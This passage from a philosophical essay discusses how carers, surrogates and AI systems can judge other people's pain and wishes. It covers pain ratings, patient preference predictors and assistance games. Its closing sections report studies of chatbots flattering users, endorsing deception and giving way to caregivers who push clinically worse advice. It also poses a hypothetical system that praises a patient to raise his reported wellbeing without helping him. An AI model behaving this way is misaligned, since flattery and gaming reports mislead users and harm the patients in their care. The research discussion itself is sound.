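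Both groups of patients had lived with and without a colostomy, so both pass Mill's test. Smith and colleagues think the former patients may have relied on a theory of how a colostomy affects someone's life instead of their memories of living with one. People whose colostomies had gone badly may also have been more eager to have them reversed. In either case, someone who wants to follow the competent judges needs something other than experience of a colostomy to decide which group to follow.

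### Which life a language model would choose

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether a language model can learn how people weigh the parts of a life. They wrote short biographies of imaginary people, varying details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 2,900 Americans read the biographies in pairs and said which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same choices before the results were published, so it could not have read them.

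When two people read the same pair of lives, they chose the same one 61% of the time. The model's choice matched a given person's about 66% of the time when the model answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. A person asked again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that the model picked the life most people truly preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs.

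Like the known average in the wrist example, the model predicts better than another person partly because it mostly follows the majority. Details about the individual, including their attitudes to work, money and long life, did not noticeably improve its predictions.

The researchers also calculated how much income people would give up for other things. When the model answered at once, its values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, its values differed from people's by 50% to 150%. The comparison for good health was uninformative because people's choices hardly depended on the sentence about health and the estimate was too uncertain. So the study doesn't yet show that models weigh illness as people do.

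Nobody in the study had lived the lives they were choosing between. They judged from the outside, as the public does when it rates life with a colostomy, so a model that predicts their choices will reproduce their mistakes. Predicting patients' own ratings would be a different test, and patients' writing would be better material for it.

### Experiences nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul argues that better information would not fully solve the problem. Some experiences change what a person cares about, and she can learn what they are like only by having them. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman can't work out beforehand how good or bad it will be for her, because she doesn't know what it will be like and may not want the same things afterwards. Paul concludes that she can't make the choice in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the one she values more.

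Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, reply that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on other people's experience. If nearly all parents like her are glad they had children, that is good evidence that she will be too, even if she can't imagine it. The women in Gilbert's speed-dating experiment predicted their own enjoyment more accurately from a stranger's rating than from imagination. Paul objects that a woman who decides by the statistics is no longer deciding from her own point of view, and that people care about keeping that point of view when a choice will shape their lives.

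Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing how good something will be is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that life as a parent will be worth 0.2 to her, a 50% chance that it will be worth 0.6 and a 20% chance that it will be worth 0.9. Its expected value is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54

and she can compare this with the value of staying childless. She doesn't need to know what any of these outcomes feels like, only how likely each is, and other people's reports can tell her something about that. What she should do about her changing preferences is more difficult. Pettigrew suggests giving some weight to what she wants now and some to what she will want later, but there is no obvious way to set the weights.

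Both replies help a learner that has never had the experience, because they replace imagination with evidence. Paul's worry about abandoning one's own point of view has less force when the choice is about somebody else, since the nurse has to rely on evidence about Mrs. L in any case. Changing preferences remain a problem for everyone. A man may say he would rather die than lose his legs, then be glad to be alive two years after losing them. More experience of losing legs would not settle which of his judgments should count.

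### The worst pain

Cluster headache attacks cause severe pain on one side of the head, around the eye or temple. They last from fifteen minutes to three hours and can come up to eight times a day. According to *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical guideline, the condition leads 55% of patients to consider suicide. The guideline quotes a patient called Thomas, who tells readers they will understand the pain if they imagine someone turning a knife in their eye for hours. Paul would doubt that imagining this is enough to understand it. Very few people have had such an attack, so nearly everyone who treats this pain or judges how much it counts knows it only from testimony.

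*Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) reports a survey of 1,604 people with cluster headache, who rated their attacks and any other painful conditions they had experienced from 0 to 10. In the U.S. Pain Foundation's *Trying to Understand Indescribable Pain*, Larry Schor, who helped run the survey, explains the advantage of having each person rate several conditions. Two people may rate the same broken arm a 3 and an 8, but someone who has had both a broken arm and a kidney stone can say which was worse. People who have experienced both conditions are the judges Mill relied on, and *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain* lists their judgments in more detail.

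| | Average rating | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 | 1,604 |
| Labour | 7.2 | 308 |
| Pancreatitis | 7.0 | 30 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 | 239 |
| Gallstones | 6.3 | 111 |
| Gunshot wound | 6.0 | 25 |
| Migraine | 5.4 | 663 |
| Broken bone | 5.2 | 868 |

Cluster headache clearly ranks highest. The ratings come from people who answered an internet survey about the condition, and they may have had unusually bad attacks or wanted others to take it seriously. They also gave one rating for many attacks from memory, so a particular attack may have been milder than 9.7. But the 2.5-point gap between cluster headache and labour would be hard to explain by these biases alone.

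The ratings are much less informative about how large the differences are. Of the 1,604 people, 72% gave their attacks a 10, and the scale can't show whether some of them suffered far more than others. It may also understate how much worse these attacks are than milder pain. Suppose a woman whose worst pain has been a broken wrist rates it an 8, while a man with cluster headache rates his own broken wrist a 5 and his attacks a 10. If the two fractures hurt equally, and both people space their numbers evenly from the same zero, his attacks would be a 16 on her scale. Nobody can check whether the fractures hurt equally, but the example shows how a scale that stops at 10 could hide much of his suffering.

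Researchers could measure the gap without the scale by asking the man how many hours of the broken wrist he would accept to avoid one hour of an attack. If he said twenty, an hour of cluster headache would count twenty times as much for him, although his ratings differ only by a factor of two. His answer might depend on whether he gave it during an attack or a month later, as the colostomy patients' answers seemed to. Only someone who had felt both pains could answer the question, but a doctor or a program could use the answer without having felt either.

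Anyone who sorts patients by their pain ratings alone will treat every 10 as equal. A man in the middle of an attack would get no priority over someone who gave a broken wrist a 10 because it was the worst pain she had ever felt. Asking each of them what other pain they had been through, and how it compared, would help a nurse or a program tell the two 10s apart.

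## Acting on someone's behalf

Mrs. L may not be able to say how her pain compares with anything else she has felt. Suppose she also develops pneumonia and can't tell anyone whether she wants to go on a ventilator. Someone else, called a surrogate, has to choose for her. In many countries surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if she were able to. This requires predicting the patient's choice, and researchers can measure how often surrogates predict correctly.

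### How often families are right

In a typical study, a patient who can still make decisions says whether she would want a treatment, such as resuscitation, if she were in a coma. A relative, acting as her surrogate, separately guesses her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median of 71% for studies of planning for dementia, but single studies ranged from 33% to 100%.

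Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand helps less than one might expect. The 2006 review found no benefit, although two studies from the 1990s in the dementia review did find one. In the experiment with couples, asking a partner helped a great deal, but only with the statements they had discussed. Similarly, a family may have talked about comas but not about ventilators for pneumonia.

Surrogates' own wishes also affect their predictions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Nearly all these surrogates had felt pain, and many had known the patient for decades, yet their predictions were wrong about a third of the time.

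### Predicting from other people's choices

A coin toss would be right only half the time, so surrogates do better than chance, though some writers say only a little better. A harder test is to compare them with a rule that predicts what most people would want. Shalowitz and colleagues based such a rule on opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance she will regain the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, they found that the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

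The rule, like the known average in the wrist example, uses no information about the individual patient. Surrogates have such information, but it gave them no overall advantage in these scenarios. The rule and the surrogates might still be wrong about different patients, in which case a surrogate who knew the rule's prediction could do better than either alone.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version called a patient preference predictor. It would use a large survey to find how treatment choices vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, then predict a patient's choice from those characteristics. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a first working example, which uses data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One of its three models used only demographic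 facts. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on one person's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. It gives the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women her age might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

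Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal, but researchers have tried simpler versions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy from a small sample of earlier answers. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a program based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios. The participants agreed with its decisions 86.7% of the time. The sample is small, and the figure isn't comparable with surrogates' 68% because accuracy depends heavily on how easy the scenarios are.

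Patients' inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be closer to the best possible than it looks.

Six of Sim's 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Their surrogate might be a doctor or a public guardian who has never spoken with them. For these people, a program would have to be more accurate than a stranger, rather than a loving relative, to be an improvement.

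### Objections about autonomy

Some critics argue that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect the patient. On one view, a surrogate should consider only the reasons that the patient herself would have considered. If Mrs. L would refuse a ventilator, her reason would be her faith or her fear of dying among machines, not that 70% of women her age refuse. The personalised predictor partly addresses this objection, since it would draw on what she wrote.

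Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this gains nothing. If Mrs. L's letters contain her views on ventilators, her daughter can read them, and will also see when Mrs. L wrote them and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will guess from what other people tend to want, and may write the guess in Mrs. L's own style, which would make it look like evidence. Marchegiani suggests a program that finds the relevant passages and shows them word for word.

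That seems the safer design when there are clear statements to find. But a person can also leave a lot of weak evidence. Mrs. L may have left hundreds of clues, such as complaints about hospitals and remarks about her mother's death. A model might combine them better than a tired relative reading them one at a time, and researchers could test whether it does.

A patient may also care who decides. Mrs. L might prefer her daughter to choose for her even if a program would be right more often. People can record this preference in advance, and a program that left it out would get one of her wishes wrong.

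In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox, who both later helped build the Swiss predictor, argue that only another autonomous person can fully respect someone's autonomy, which rules out any program without consciousness. They add that families would find it hard to overrule a program known to be more accurate, so in practice its prediction would determine the decision. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer that the program is only meant to supply information, and that knowing whether Grandpa would want treatment helps a family even if nobody understands why. This reply works if the family really makes the decision, so the worry that families will defer to the program is harder to dismiss than the worry about consciousness.

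### When to ask

How accurate a prediction must be depends on what a mistake would cost and what it would cost to find out. Suppose a wrong choice costs 10 and asking costs 1, which might stand for waking someone up. If the guess is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), so it is better than asking only if

10(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.9

If a mistake is 10 times as bad as having to ask, acting on guesses that are right 68% of the time, as the surrogates' were, is on average 3.2 times as bad as asking. Asking would therefore be worthwhile even if it were three times as much trouble. If a mistake is only twice as bad as having to ask, as when someone brings the wrong blanket, a guess that is right more than half the time is good enough. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the guess must be right more than 99.9% of the time.

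The calculation holds only if asking always produces the right answer. If Mrs. L's answers were right only 95% of the time, the expected loss from asking would be 1 plus 0.5 for mistakes, and the threshold for acting on a guess would fall to 85%.

Whether a program should guess or ask depends on how likely it is to be right about the particular decision. Suppose a wrong guess counts as a loss of 10 and asking counts as a loss of 1. A program is right 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on half of its decisions and 81% on the other half. Always guessing gives an average loss of 1 per decision, and so does always asking. Guessing in the easy half and asking in the hard half reduces the average loss to 0.55. This requires the program to tell the two halves apart, and the smaller models that Sun and colleagues tested were poor at predicting where people would disagree.

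### People who cannot be asked

If nobody can ask the patient, the surrogate has to compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Mrs. L would refuse the ventilator. Suppose also that treating her against her wishes would do 3 units of harm, because doctors could stop later, while letting her die when she wanted treatment would do 10. Withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and giving it 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. On these numbers the surrogate should begin treatment, even though Mrs. L would probably have refused it. A program that reported only "she would refuse" would leave out the probability the surrogate needs for this comparison.

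Nobody can check such a prediction afterwards. If Mrs. L dies, she can't say whether the choice was right, and Earp and colleagues point out that if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before the illness. The disability paradox makes such a change quite likely. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, especially those about to lose that ability. They also think surrogates should pay attention to whatever patients can still express. If Mrs. L seems to enjoy her days, that may be a reason to treat her even if she once wrote that she would rather die than have dementia.

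Newborns, animals and some people with severe intellectual disabilities have never been able to make such choices, so surrogates have no earlier choices to base a prediction on and usually try to act in their best interests instead. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using preference predictors for these decisions as well. But a predictor trained on adults' choices can't show what a newborn feels. Behaviour, stress hormones and healing can provide evidence, and a program could use this evidence as a doctor does.

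### The assistance game

Many decisions are less final, and a carer can learn from one before making the next. Computer scientists study this situation as an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant both want the outcome that is best by the human's standards, but only the human knows what those standards are. The assistant starts with a range of possibilities, updates its estimate based on what the human says and does, and acts on that estimate. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that early versions of the game allowed about ten possible goals or fewer, and describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

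Suppose a tablet relieves Mrs. L's pain but makes her drowsy. A care program starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer alertness or relief. It assumes she would push the tablet away 80% of the time if she preferred alertness and 20% of the time if she preferred relief. She pushes it away, so the probability that she prefers alertness becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

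Under the 90% rule, the program should still ask her or her daughter. If she pushes away the next tablet too, the probability rises to 94% and the program stops offering the tablets.

The program can do this without having experienced pain, but only if its assumptions about her behaviour are correct. If Mrs. L pushes tablets away because they are hard to swallow, she would do so equally often whichever she preferred. Her behaviour would then be no evidence of her preference, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. Instead the program is 94% sure, and more observations would only increase its confidence. Because it has stopped asking, it may leave her in pain.

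Another mistake is to assume that people act only to get things done, when they also act to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that standard methods of inferring goals from efficient behaviour can reach a limit on what they learn. In a block-building task, for example, when two moves are equally good for a builder, she may pick the one that shows her partner what she is making. A robot that doesn't expect her to communicate this way would miss the hint.

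Someone's choices, even when interpreted correctly, reveal only what she wants. What she wants may be close to what matters on a desire theory of welfare, at least if she is well informed, but it may not be on a hedonist theory, because people often mispredict how their choices will make them feel.

### Better reports without better lives

In the assistance game, the system tries to do what the person wants. A simpler system might choose whatever it predicts will produce the best report, which can go wrong even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose Mr. Dahl's back hurts and the simpler system can do one of two things for him.

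| | Change in welfare | Change in reported wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust his medicine | +2 | +2 |
| Praise his courage just before he fills in the form | 0 | +3 |

The system correctly predicts both reports and chooses praise. Mr. Dahl would have been better off with the medicine.

A close match between reports and welfare in past data doesn't prevent this. Suppose a carer has 100 possible actions. Of these, 33 have no effect on Mr. Dahl's welfare, 33 raise it by 1 and 33 raise it by 2, and his reports change by the same amounts. The last action is the praise. Across all 100 actions, the correlation between welfare and reports is 0.94, which would be an excellent result on any of the tests of prediction. But the system picks the action with the highest predicted report, which is the praise, the only action where the report is wrong. Someone who only wanted to know how Mr. Dahl was doing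 could rely on his reports nearly all the time, because few carers would happen to praise him at that moment, but a system that searches for high reports will praise him then every day.

### Models trained on approval

The approval that developers use to train chatbots is also a kind of report. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. After flattering answers, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced they were in the right. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the model more. This resembles the praise for Mr. Dahl, since approval went up while the users' relationships may have suffered.

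Newer models still give undeserved praise, mostly on questions with no established correct answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses about moral reasoning, but only 1.3% of those about economics. The figures for moral reasoning were 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Position* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering.

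Researchers disagree about how much of models' flattery comes from training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which training them to be assistants increased flattery. It also cites an earlier finding that some models flatter before that stage. They could have learned to do so from text written by people, which contains plenty of flattery.

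The problem is worse when someone other than the user will live with the result. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases in which someone asks for advice about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. In some conversations the caregiver kept asking for an option that is worse according to clinical guidance. For cases where a model gave appropriate advice when first asked neutrally, the table shows how often it gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges.

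| | Caregiver stated no preference | Caregiver wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The true differences may be smaller, because a language model judged the advice. On a sample of conversations, its ratings showed a gap of 47 percentage points, while those of two medical trainees showed gaps of 20 and 17. The caregivers were also simulated, and were more persistent than many real ones.

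In some of the eldercare cases, the researchers had the patient, rather than an adult child, make the same request. The models gave way about equally often. If Mrs. L herself asks for less treatment, giving way may show respect for her, but giving way to her daughter does so only if the request reflects what Mrs. L wants. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, a question about the patient's wishes or a suggestion to check them appeared in only 12.6% of the responses where the models' advice first became inappropriate and 17.5% of the final responses where it had stayed appropriate.

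### Whether having felt pain would help

A learner that had felt pain could check what reports mean against its own experience. A nurse who has had a bad back knows that praise didn't stop it hurting, so she has reason to doubt Mr. Dahl's rating if it improves by 3 after a compliment. She may also remember telling a doctor she was fine because she didn't want to be a nuisance, and so pay closer attention to a patient who says the same while gripping the bed rail.

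But other evidence can provide the same check. Mr. Dahl's sleep, how far he walks and how often he asks for painkillers would all show that his back was no better. Many people have also written about hiding their pain from doctors, so a language model can learn that "I'm fine" is sometimes false.

People who have felt pain make these mistakes too. They flatter each other, clinicians underestimate their patients' pain, and surrogates let their own wishes influence their predictions. The participants who preferred flattering answers had presumably all been hurt, as had the people whose approval developers use to train models, yet both groups still rewarded flattery.

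Even a perfect understanding of Mr. Dahl's pain would not help if the system's only aim were a high rating. It could know that the praise does nothing for his back and still choose it. Changing the aim helps more directly. When Mishra and colleagues told models to put the patient's care first in the cases about children, inappropriate advice under pressure fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers could also reward the system for how Mr. Dahl is sleeping and moving a week later, and have someone the system never talks to collect his ratings.
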